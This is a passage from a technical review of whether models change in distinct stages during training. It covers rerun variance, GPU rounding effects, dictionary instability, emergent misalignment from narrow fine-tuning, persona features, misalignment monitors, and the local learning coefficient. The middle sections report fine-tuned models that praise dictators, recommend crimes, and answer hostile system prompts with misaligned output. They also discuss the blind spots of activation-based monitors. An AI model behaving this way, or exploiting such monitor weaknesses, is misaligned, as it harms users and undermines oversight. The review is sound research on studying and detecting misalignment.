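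The bound matters even more when someone tests many checkpoints to find the stage at which the model leaves its band. If the base model had a one-in-five chance of being the odd one out at each of twelve independent checkpoints, it would have a 93% chance of being the odd one out at least once. Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but four reruns would still be too few to determine when a change happened this way.

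Reruns from one base model also don't show how results vary between base models. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared models that differed only in their pretraining seed. The models' representations diverged early in pretraining and stayed different, and the models also differed in how well they generalised after fine-tuning. A change that recurs in 20 reruns from one base model might therefore not appear in reruns from another.

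### Training that stays at the edge of its band

DPO moved the graph by 0.0327 on average after 12 updates, 0.0329 after 29 and 0.0342 after 60, so five times as much training made almost no difference to the displacement. The displacement under GRPO was just as stable, and in one run it barely changed between updates 100, 200 and 300.

A run inside the band may still share a real change with the other runs. Suppose every run replaces the same s edges, plus r edges of its own by chance. A run then differs from the base by s + r edges, and two runs differ by 2r. For DPO at 29 updates, the two averages are 167 and 164 edges, which gives r = 82 and s = 85, so about half of the change would be shared. But the base graph may also contain some edges by chance, if tiny numerical differences decide which edges make the top 10,000. In that case a run differs from the base by s + 2r edges, and s is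 only 3. The flat curve fits this second explanation better, since a shared effect of training would probably grow between 12 and 60 updates.

GRPO clearly improved the model's function calling, raising its accuracy on 100 held-out problems from 0.53 to about 0.89, while the gain from SFT was only 0.11 and could have been chance. But the graph comes from general text and the accuracy from function calls, so these results do not show that reinforcement learning improves behaviour without changing the features. When Chen and colleagues also built graphs from function-calling prompts, the variation between runs was about 25 times as large, and even the change from SFT did not stand out from it.

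The finding that SFT moves features more than reinforcement learning does agrees with Shi and colleagues' crosscoder results. Whether SFT also moves them more than DPO probably depends on the training setup, since the DPO runs used a tenth of the learning rate and 398 pairs of answers instead of 900 examples. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues found the opposite order in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, where they trained one model on the same data with six different losses. SFT and two closely related losses produced almost the same weight update, while DPO moved the weights in a direction orthogonal to theirs and changed the representations far more.

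### A trend that came from the hardware

Chen and colleagues originally reported that the effect of DPO grew with training. None of the four runs was outside the band after 12 updates, two were after 29, and all four were after 60. A reader looking for a distinct stage could easily have concluded that DPO starts to reorganise the features between 12 and 60 updates.

After submitting the paper, the researchers noticed that they had built the base graph on one type of GPU and the DPO graphs on others. They rebuilt the base graph on a newer type, with the same weights, text and code, and it changed by 0.0367, about as much as it changes when the model is retrained with a new seed. Once all the graphs came from the same type of GPU, the counts were three, one and three, and the researchers withdrew their claim.

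The likely cause is rounding. The models ran in bf16, a number format with only two or three significant digits, and different GPUs can round the same calculation differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the probability of a model's top token typically varies by a few thousandths between GPU types. Such differences can grow over a long answer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy on a set of competition problems varied by up to 9% with the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size. In a co-activation graph, many edges have nearly the same weight as the 10,000th, so a slight change can reorder them.

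The false trend also depended on counting runs outside a band, because the displacement was nearly flat in both versions. In the corrected data, all twelve DPO runs lie between 0.0317 and 0.0367, and the upper edges of the three bands lie between 0.0325 and 0.0334. The runs are so close to these edges that very small shifts change the count. For instance, the count at 12 updates rose from zero to three mainly because the upper edge of the band fell from 0.0357 to 0.0325.

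### One checkpoint per method

Tulu 3 is a public post-training recipe for Llama-3.1-8B with a published checkpoint after each method. Its reinforcement learning exists in two versions that start from the same DPO model, one using PPO (an older reinforcement-learning method) and one using GRPO. Chen and colleagues measured the displacement for each step:

| Comparison | Displacement |
|---|---|
| Base to SFT | 0.331 |
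| SFT to DPO | 0.204 |
| DPO to PPO | 0.042 |
| DPO to GRPO | 0.094 |
| PPO to GRPO | 0.097 |

SFT and DPO account for most of the change here, and neither reinforcement-learning step is larger than the distance between the two final models. That distance is a poor estimate of the variation between reruns, because the two versions differ in method and recipe as well as by chance. Even with two true reruns, the p-value could not be lower than 1/3. There is no second public DPO model from this recipe, so the variation between DPO runs is unknown. The LoRA runs on Qwen can't be used to estimate it, because Tulu 3 trained all the weights on 271,000 pairs of answers.

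The checkpoints look like a staircase when plotted in order only because each method has one checkpoint. The displacements along the PPO branch sum to 0.577, but no checkpoint is more than about 0.40 from the base model, so some later changes must undo or overlap with earlier ones.

### A changed graph without a known mechanism

The SFT result does not depend on learned features. Chen and colleagues replaced the trained dictionary encoders with random directions, keeping the same number of features and the same sparsity. SFT stood out from the variation between GRPO runs by 16.4 standard deviations, compared with 15.9 for the trained dictionary. They tried only one random dictionary, but the result fits with *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where dictionaries whose directions could move only slightly from a random start sometimes reconstructed activations as usefully as fully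 trained ones. The displacement is evidence that the activations changed, but not that the features with readable names are the right units for describing the change.

An edge can disappear from the graph without the causal link behind it weakening. SFT dropped 138 edges that the base model and all the GRPO models kept, and 86 of these led to one layer-22 feature that fires on digits, spaces and markup. The source features that lost the most weight fire on boilerplate and common function words, which might suggest that SFT taught the model to pay less attention to boilerplate. But when Chen and colleagues removed such source features from the activations, the layer-22 feature became 4.9% more active in the base model and 5.7% more active in the SFT model. The sources were therefore suppressing it, and no less strongly after SFT.

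They then ran a larger test, planned in advance, on 4,816 new passages. They compared layer-14 features that were sources of edges only in the SFT graph with features that were sources only in the base graph. In each model, they replaced these features' contributions with those from another passage and measured the change Δ in the model's predictions. If the SFT-only features had taken on a new role during training, this difference should be positive:

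J = [Δ(SFT model, SFT-only) − Δ(SFT model, base-only)] − [Δ(base model, SFT-only) − Δ(base model, base-only)]

J was slightly but clearly negative, at −0.016 for graphs of 10,000 edges and −0.027 for graphs of 5,000. The researchers did not interpret J for graphs of 2,000 edges, because replacing the base-only features had less effect than replacing random ones. The SFT-only features matter to the SFT model's predictions. With 10,000 edges, replacing them in that model had 12 times the average effect of replacing random features (3.5 times by the median). But they also mattered in the base model, and the test does not support the idea that SFT built a new mechanism out of them.

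### Dictionaries have reruns too

Chen and colleagues used the same frozen dictionaries for every model, but researchers who train a new dictionary for each checkpoint must also allow for noise from the dictionaries themselves. Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for the small model Pythia-160M had only 42% of their features in common, which was still more than for Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine dictionaries, around 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

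*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used a dictionary of 15 features, and on average 93% of them matched across seeds. Making a dictionary larger adds few stable features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used a million-feature dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input, and only about 22,000 of its features recurred.

Features that fail to recur are not always meaningless. Paulo and Belrose found accurate descriptions for many of them. But they tend to be rare and specific. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and that their descriptions mention word fragments more than three times as often. So if a rare feature for a word fragment seems to appear halfway through post-training, retraining the dictionary might have produced it by chance.

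High agreement can also mislead. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the dictionaries in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same random seed. They suspect this is why earlier researchers could match features between neighbouring layers so well. Researchers who retrain dictionaries therefore need to rerun both the post-training and the dictionary training, and a change in the features should exceed the variation across both kinds of rerun.

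### Dense and sparse measures of change

A dense measure compares whole activations, while a sparse one compares the features that a dictionary finds in them. The two can give very different impressions of the same training run. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on several tasks and compared it with the starting model every 400 examples. For a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the cosine similarities at layer 22 were:

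| Training examples | Raw activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.971 | 0.740 |
| 800 | 0.966 | 0.678 |
| 1,200 | 0.963 | 0.637 |
| 1,600 | 0.962 | 0.602 |
| 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The paper concludes that the stable activations hide a large change in meaning. That may be true, but part of the gap could come from how the two measures work. Activations often have a large component that is nearly the same for every token. Suppose this component has length 10 and the token-specific part has length 2. If training replaced the entire token-specific part with a perpendicular one of the same length, the cosine between the old and new activations would still be 100/104, or about 0.96. The dictionary subtracts a constant offset before computing features, which can remove much of the common component. Subtracting the mean activation before taking the dense cosine would make the comparison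 fairer.

Sparse measures can also exaggerate changes. If a feature has a threshold of 1 and its score falls from 1.05 to 0.95, its activation drops from 1.05 to zero. With TopK, any newly active feature pushes out another. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that adding a fitting adjective to a prompt can switch off features for the noun it describes, even though the noun is still in the prompt. Chen and colleagues saw a similar exaggeration in their GRPO model. The change in the dictionary's reconstruction had three times the squared length of the change in the activations, and the two pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine of 0.26.

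A cosine of 0.56 does not by itself show a bigger change than one of 0.96, because each has to be compared with its own rerun band, and the Gemma study has no reruns. Where Chen and colleagues had reruns, dense and sparse measures gave the same result for SFT. All 20 LoRA runs fell outside their rerun bands on two measures that use no dictionary, as they did on the co-activation graph.

In the Gemma results, the sparse similarity falls at every checkpoint, but 59% of the total fall in the table came before the first measurement. For mathematics and safety training, the shares were 71% and 81%. As in the run that Du and colleagues followed, this early fall could have been gradual or sudden.

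The SFT runs of Chen and colleagues meet part of test 3, because the change recurs and exceeds the differences between reruns, but they do not show that its timing recurs. The study does not meet test 1, because SFT has no intermediate checkpoints and the DPO and GRPO curves show no clear change that could be dated. It does not meet test 2 for the same reason, although dense and sparse measures both show that SFT changed the model. The size of the SFT change passes the part of test 4 about thresholds and metrics, because the change also stands out in smaller graphs and without a dictionary. The apparent growth under DPO fails that part. The Gemma study meets none of the four tests.

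## Sudden changes in behaviour during narrow fine-tuning

In several of the runs described so far, most of the internal change fell between two neighbouring checkpoints, so it could have been sudden or gradual. Emergent misalignment is the best-known candidate for an abrupt change in post-training. It happens when fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts that a model trained this way praises dictators and recommends crimes, but that the effect largely disappears if the training prompts present the same code as material for a security course.

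Researchers usually measure the effect with a judge, another language model that scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions they had selected and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

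### A turn in the adapter near update 200

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal transition to match the sudden change in behaviour. They report that Turner and colleagues had earlier found a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime, with internal signals that accompanied the change in behaviour.

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Training ran in three phases of about 700 updates, in the order bad-good-bad or good-bad-good. One set-up used a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which changes a weight matrix by the product of two vectors, so everything it adds to the activations lies along one direction. The other used rank-32 adapters throughout the model. The researchers saved a checkpoint every five updates and measured how sharply the adapter's path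 through weight space bends:

c(t) = cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

Here vₜ is one of the adapter's vectors after update t. If the path is straight, the earlier and later points lie on opposite sides of vₜ and c is −1. If the path reverses direction at vₜ, c is +1, and if it turns at a right angle, c is 0.

In the first bad phase of the rank-1 run, c spiked near update 200. The spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, which had begun as soon as the model trained on risky advice. The spike did not recur in later phases, where c rose and fell in waves whether the model was getting better or worse.

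Nadaf objects that Rao and colleagues report this cosine without a null, meaning the value to expect if nothing special is happening. We can work one out for a simple case. Suppose that every five updates the adapter makes the same systematic movement plus a random one of its own, and that the random parts are perpendicular to everything else, as they nearly are in a space with many dimensions. If the systematic part has length d and the random part length n, the expected cosine is −d²/(d² + n²):

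| Systematic movement relative to random | Local cosine |
|---|---|
| Three times as large | −0.9 |
| Equal | −0.5 |
| A third as large | −0.1 |

The value of c can rise from −0.9 to −0.1 because the adapter's steady movement has slowed, even if its direction never changes. Rao and colleagues leave out points where the adapter moved less than a fixed distance, which removes the noisiest values but does not distinguish a change in direction from a slowdown.

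Rao and colleagues' evidence that the spike had no behavioural effect is also weaker than it first appears. As the paper is written, they compare the spike from the rank-1 run with misalignment rates from the rank-32 run. They also describe judging the answers at every 25th checkpoint, which would be every 125 updates, so they could have missed a brief change in behaviour near update 200. The gradient norm of the rank-32 run spiked at about the same point, and they call that spike spurious. Two runs with different adapters might share such a spike if they saw the same unusual batch of data. The spike is in the weights, and they did not measure whether any feature changed with it.

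### Realignment and the length of answers

The return to good behaviour looked even more abrupt. The misalignment rate had dropped sharply after five updates (40 examples) on safe advice. The model then stayed aligned through another phase of training on bad data.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they shortened the safe answers to match, the realigned model could become misaligned again. Their abstract also states that rapid realignment largely disappeared, but the results they describe most clearly show the loss of immunity to renewed misalignment. Nadaf interprets the result in this narrower way and points out that the difference in length came from safe answers Rao and colleagues had generated themselves. The difference therefore does not cast doubt on earlier demonstrations of emergent misalignment that used other data.

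Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also found fast realignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 updates with four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, brought the score down to 0.5% in the same number of updates. Some other kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 updates, so the model did not recover all at once.

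### Learning the task before misbehaving

If misalignment appears well after a model has learned its narrow task, the two look more like separate stages. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. At each checkpoint, every model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. They called a model misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

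Only two models, both above 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both of the seeds tried. Three others did so with one seed. For each of these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint without a significant difference:

| Last safe update | Task learned by then | Run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93.3% | DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 |
| 8 | 100% | DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 |
| 12 | 75.1% | Qwen3-235B, seed 200 |
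| 24 | 96.6% | Qwen3-235B, seed 100 |
| 28 | 87.2% | Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 |
| 32 | 100% | Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 |
| 36 | 98.5% | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 |

On average, 93% of task learning happened before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task learning.

The spacing of these checkpoints is uncertain. The text puts them five updates apart, but every safe update in the table is a multiple of four and none is a multiple of five. If the true spacing was four, each interval covered about 512 training examples, a tenth of the whole run. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with seed 100, the gap between the insecure and secure versions stayed near zero until update 8 and then grew sharply. This is the study's best example of a sudden change in behaviour, though the checkpoints are too far apart to rule out a gradual rise.

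The dates also depend on a significance test. Llama-3.1-70B with seed 100 had a final gap of 0.99 points and counts as aligned because its p-value was 0.051. Qwen3-235B with the same seed had a gap of 1.02 and counts as misaligned. Such a test also becomes more sensitive as the sample grows. Suppose the gap widens by 0.15 points from each checkpoint to the next, and scores have a standard deviation of 2.5. With 720 completions per model, a gap of about 0.26 is significant, so misalignment would be dated to the second checkpoint. With 72 completions, the gap would have to reach 0.82, so misalignment would be dated to the sixth, even though the gap grows at the same constant rate.

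The test compares two particular models, so it cannot show whether the difference between them is larger than the variation between reruns of either recipe. The two seeds give some idea of how consistent the timing is. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the same last safe update with both seeds, while Qwen3-235B's moved from update 24, more than halfway through the run, to update 12, less than a third of the way through.

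Misalignment came earlier when models were trained on reckless medical advice. All twelve models became misaligned, most within the first few updates, and on average only 38.6% of the learning had happened by the last safe checkpoint. This figure is based on training loss and the 93% on a test of the task, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, no model could keep 90% of its progress and avoid misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein think misalignment appeared early because medical advice about patient safety is close to what their alignment test measures. If so, the delay in the code runs comes from the difference between the training data and the test, and is not a general feature of how misalignment develops.

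In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the narrow lesson from the broad one by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This is a reason to doubt that the two lessons can always be separated, though it does not contradict the success of early stopping, which accepts a somewhat higher loss.

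A model can score as safe on ordinary prompts and still have changed. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped models hostile system prompts, such as an instruction to be evil. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the 52% to 53% of the fully trained model and far above the 21% to 27% of the version trained on secure code. Part of the change was apparently in place before the usual test detected it. This was not the case for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose early-stopped model was closer to the secure version.

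### What a judge's cut-off hides

Inferring a bend in the representation from a bend in a behavioural curve is risky because the misalignment rate has a built-in cut-off, like the thresholded feature in the first section. Nadaf found that a judge's alignment scores took only about ten values, so a rate with a cut-off at 30 mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score. A small internal change in the fine-tuned model can therefore shift the rate a lot if it moves the judge's score from that value to the next one up or down.

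Judge models also disagree with people and with each other. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, scored 200 answers by hand, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with their judge's. Schreiber and Goldstein found the same figure between two judge models. With this level of agreement, judges' scores can be used to distinguish a badly misaligned model from an aligned one, but not to determine when a small change happened to within a few updates.

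To avoid the cut-off, Nadaf measured how much more probability the model assigns to a fixed misaligned answer than to a fixed aligned one of the same length. This margin is an average of log-probabilities, so it can show a shift long before the model writes a misaligned answer. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code, and on the same code with an educational framing, and measured the margin at six checkpoints.

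The gradient at the first update predicted which prompts' margins would move most, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The relation was as steep at update 20 as at update 375, so the part of the shift that the first gradient predicts was complete by update 20. At the end of training, the judge still did not find the expected higher rate of misaligned answers after insecure code. The rates were 1.8% to 5.2% after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version.

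Nadaf's result shows that internal preferences can shift early while judged behaviour hardly changes. But most of the shift had little to do with misalignment, since the educational code raised the margin too. There was no checkpoint before update 20, so it is unclear whether the shift was sudden.

### Persona features

Researchers can use a dictionary to find which features contribute to the change in behaviour. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used one with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their mean activation had risen. They then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that changed misalignment most.

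The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a model to play such a character. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. How much its activation increased separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned such personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning amplifies them because they make the bad answers more likely.

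Later work broadly agrees. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning four open models on misaligned data amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and suppressed features for the assistant's identity. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" feature whose activation fell more than any other's in misaligned models. Restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1%.

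These studies compare a model before and after fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether the features changed before the behaviour did. Wang and colleagues came closest by varying the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. The toxic persona feature was clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code. Because each share was tested in a separate, finished training run, the experiment shows that the feature responds to a smaller share of bad data than the misalignment score does, but not whether it changes earlier in training.

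Even this lead may be partly due to how activation and misalignment are measured. The feature's mean activation is continuous, while the misalignment score counts only answers that pass a strict cut-off. If both reflected one quantity that rises smoothly with the share of bad data, the activation would still appear to rise first. The lead is useful for a warning system either way, but it is not evidence that the representation changes in a separate stage.

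Nadaf's experiments support the idea that the relevant structure already exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model, before fine-tuning, the same text under a reckless and a cautious persona, and used the differences in its activations to define a small subspace. Removing that subspace from the activations during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed almost nothing. Removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the intervention may have removed the model's ability to adopt any persona. If fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing features, their activations should rise and few new features should appear. A frozen dictionary could track such a rise well.

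But tracking one persona feature may not be enough. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models. In an Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a mean cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. They also found that misbehaviour weakens steadily as questions get further from the training data, measured in the base model's activations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They take this as evidence against a wholesale switch of persona. It also means that a single misalignment rate averages over questions on which the model's behaviour may change at different times.

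### Watching activations and behaviour together

The obvious experiment is to measure persona features and behaviour at closely spaced checkpoints of the same run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) still lists tracking representation and behaviour together as future work, though two studies with contrasting approaches have come close.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, an ICLR workshop study, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data with three levels of error. They saved a checkpoint every two updates to track behaviour closely. Their judge's score is the average of the numbers it might have written, weighted by their probabilities, which avoids both the cut-off and the clustered scores.

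When fine-tuned on flawed medical data, the model began making things up at update 2 and giving malicious answers at updates 14 to 16. By update 20, the malice score reached 31 out of 100 with mildly flawed data and 47 with strongly flawed data. The score is continuous and rose quickly, with several checkpoints falling within the rise.

Park and colleagues report that fabrication comes 18 to 22 checkpoints before malice. The onsets they give are only 12 to 14 updates (six or seven checkpoints) apart, so they must have used some other definition for the larger figure. The order is not very surprising, because training on false medical advice trains fabrication directly. In the mathematics runs, they date the onset of malice to updates 160 to 186, although the score stayed below 0.75 throughout. They did not measure activations, so the study dates only changes in behaviour.

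In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured activations and the misalignment rate every ten updates, in four models with three seeds each. Instead of dictionary features, they used seven fixed directions in the activations, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. For each model, they fitted a monitor that predicts the misalignment rate from how far the activations have moved along these directions, and tested it on new datasets. In 24 runs where the misalignment rate passed 6%, the monitor raised an alarm before that point in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four.

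So activations and behaviour usually crossed the cut-off together, to within ten updates. But the monitor had been trained to reproduce the misalignment rate, and its alarm used the same 6% cut-off, so a good monitor would show this agreement whether the underlying change was sudden or gradual. A version that used dictionary features did much worse, missing 32% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 1.8% for the version that used the seven traits.

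In the same study, Nghiem and colleagues trained the models on identical questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or harmless answers. In the Llama and Qwen models, training on the harmless answers moved the activations 72% and 65% as far as training on the dangerous ones. Yet across all four models, misalignment stayed below 0.5% after training on the harmless answers and reached 7% to 26% after training on the dangerous ones. Someone who measured only how far the activations moved could therefore mistake ordinary fine-tuning for the onset of misalignment.

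None of this evidence passes all four tests for a stage. The medical runs by Park and colleagues come closest to passing test 1, because the rise was spread over several checkpoints, but only for behaviour. The results from Nghiem and colleagues partly pass test 2, since activations and behaviour usually cross together, but the spike that Rao and colleagues found fails it. No result passes test 3, because the timing recurred for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-235B, and neither had more than two seeds. Most of the reported dates fail test 4 because of cut-offs in the judge's scores, the significance test and the 6% alarm. The persona features pass none of the tests, because Wang and colleagues did not track them through training.

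## Stages in pretraining and the local learning coefficient

The best evidence that models learn in stages comes from pretraining, and the standard example is the induction head. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an induction head uses this to complete repeated patterns. If "Durs" was followed by "ley" earlier in a text, the head makes "ley" more likely the next time "Durs" appears. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier context, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump. When the experimenters changed the architecture so that the heads could form more easily, the improvement came earlier, which is better evidence of a causal link than the timing alone.

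Developmental interpretability is a research programme that looks for more changes of this kind. It is based on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Its main measurement is the local learning coefficient (LLC).

### The volume of nearby good weights

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC at a local minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

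V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the LLC and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and λ alone sets how fast the volume shrinks. A low λ means that it shrinks slowly, so there are many ways to change the weights without doing much harm.

For the loss w², the good weights lie between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. For w⁴ the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. For (xy)², the good weights form a cross along the two axes, because the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero. Within the square from −1 to 1, the area of the cross is

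4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

so λ is 1/2 again, but the extra logarithm makes the multiplicity 2.

| Loss | Volume at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Volume at ε = 10⁻⁶ | Shrinks by a factor of | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.020 | 0.0020 | 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 0.200 | 0.0632 | 3.2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| (xy)² | 0.224 | 0.0316 | 7.1 | 1/2 | 2 |

Fitting a plain power law to the last row would give an exponent of about 0.43 instead of 0.5. The LLC describes the limit as ε approaches 0, so measurements at any finite ε can differ from it.

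Independent directions make additive contributions to λ. If the loss rises quadratically in all d weights, λ is d/2, and a weight that has no effect contributes nothing, so the LLC resembles a count of the parameters in use. The LLC does not depend on steepness. The loss 100w² has the same LLC as w² because the factor of 100 changes c but not the exponent.

### When a more complex solution wins

The theory predicts sudden changes for a Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it with each example. After n examples, the probability near a given minimum is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the free energy:

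F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the average loss per example at the minimum. After n examples, weights whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum are very improbable. The remaining volume is about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm gives the second term, λ log n.

Suppose that solution B has a lower loss than solution A but a higher LLC. B has the lower free energy when

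n(L_A − L_B) > (λ_B − λ_A) log n

With a loss gap of 0.01 and an LLC gap of 20, B becomes more probable than A when n / log n exceeds 2,000, which happens near n = 19,800. (The two sides also cross near n = 1, where the formula does not apply.) The switch is abrupt, even though neither solution changes. The odds are about 1,100 to 1 for A at 19,000 examples and about 57,000 to 1 for B at 21,000. Terms that the formula leaves out would move the crossover somewhat, but would not make it gradual.

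This result describes how a posterior changes as the amount of data, n, grows. Gradient training repeatedly updates one set of weights, and the number of updates is not n. The network may never find B, or may remain stuck at A long after B has become more probable. Lau and colleagues state that only Bayesian learning has a rigorous account of how the LLC biases a model towards some solutions, though they suspect that gradient training has a similar bias. Experiments on very small autoencoders found sudden transitions under both kinds of learning, which gives the analogy some support, but extending it to language models is an added assumption.

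Gradient training can also produce stages without any posterior. Take two weights whose product u should equal a target s. If the weights start out small and equal, gradient descent on the loss ½(s − u)² gives

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The product barely moves at first, then rises quickly and levels off. Starting from 0.001, it reaches half its target after 1.04 units of time if s is 4, and after 3.45 if s is 1. A model that learns both products at once will therefore show two separate drops in loss. Barez and colleagues describe the general version, saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which training slows near a series of flat regions of the loss. Because these dynamics also produce stages, finding stages in a real model would not show that the free energy argument is the right explanation.

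### Sampling around a checkpoint

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead measure how much the loss rises when the weights wander around a checkpoint w*. They sample weights with probability proportional to

exp(−tL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

and estimate the LLC as

λ̂ = t · (average L(w) − L(w*))

The parameter t controls how strongly the samples concentrate where the loss is low, and γ keeps them near the checkpoint. When γ = 0, the average of tw² is exactly 1/2 and the average of tw⁴ is exactly 1/4, so the estimate is correct in both simple cases.

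The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step computes the gradient on a small batch of data, moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. A step takes about as much compute as a training step. Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices and whose true coefficients mathematicians have worked out. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. The chains in these tests ran for 10,000 to 50,000 steps, and the estimates used only the last tenth of each chain. The true value isn't available for a language model, so researchers can only compare estimates made with the same settings.

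The step size matters most. If it is too small, the sampler does not spread out enough before the run ends, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the sampler diverges numerically. The strength of the term that keeps the sampler near the checkpoint's weights also matters. If this term is too weak, the sampler can move to a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. If it is too strong, it can hide the geometry the method is meant to measure.

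The effect of a strong tether is easy to work out for a direction in which the loss is ½hw². The direction should contribute 1/2 whatever its steepness h, but with the tether it contributes

½ · th / (th + γ)

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) used a t of 21.7 and a γ of 100 for its main language model. With those settings, a direction contributes 0.09 to the estimate if h is 1 and 0.26 if h is 5. The estimate can therefore rise just because the loss has become steeper, even if the true LLC has not changed. The paper also compared the LLC with two standard measures of curvature in a second, smaller model and found that the LLC sometimes moved in the opposite direction to them. This shows that the estimate measures more than curvature, but the tether in that model was much weaker.

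*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the tether ad hoc and proposes measuring local volume from a few samples instead.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The LLC is defined at a local minimum, but a checkpoint in the middle of training is usually not at one. Cai (2026) shows in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* that on a slope with no curvature, the samples drift downhill, their average loss falls below the checkpoint's, and the estimate becomes −t²‖g‖²/γ, where g is the gradient. Hoogland and colleagues found that their estimates were stable throughout training if the tether was strong enough, but they consider why the method works away from a minimum an open question.

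Cai avoids the checkpoint's loss by using the variance of the sampled losses:

λ̂ = t² · variance of L(w)

For w² this gives 1/2, the same as the average did, and adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the result. But researchers measure each loss on a small batch, and the noise from the choice of batch adds to the variance. Cai evaluates every sampled set of weights on several batches, estimates the noise from how much the losses differ between batches, and subtracts it.

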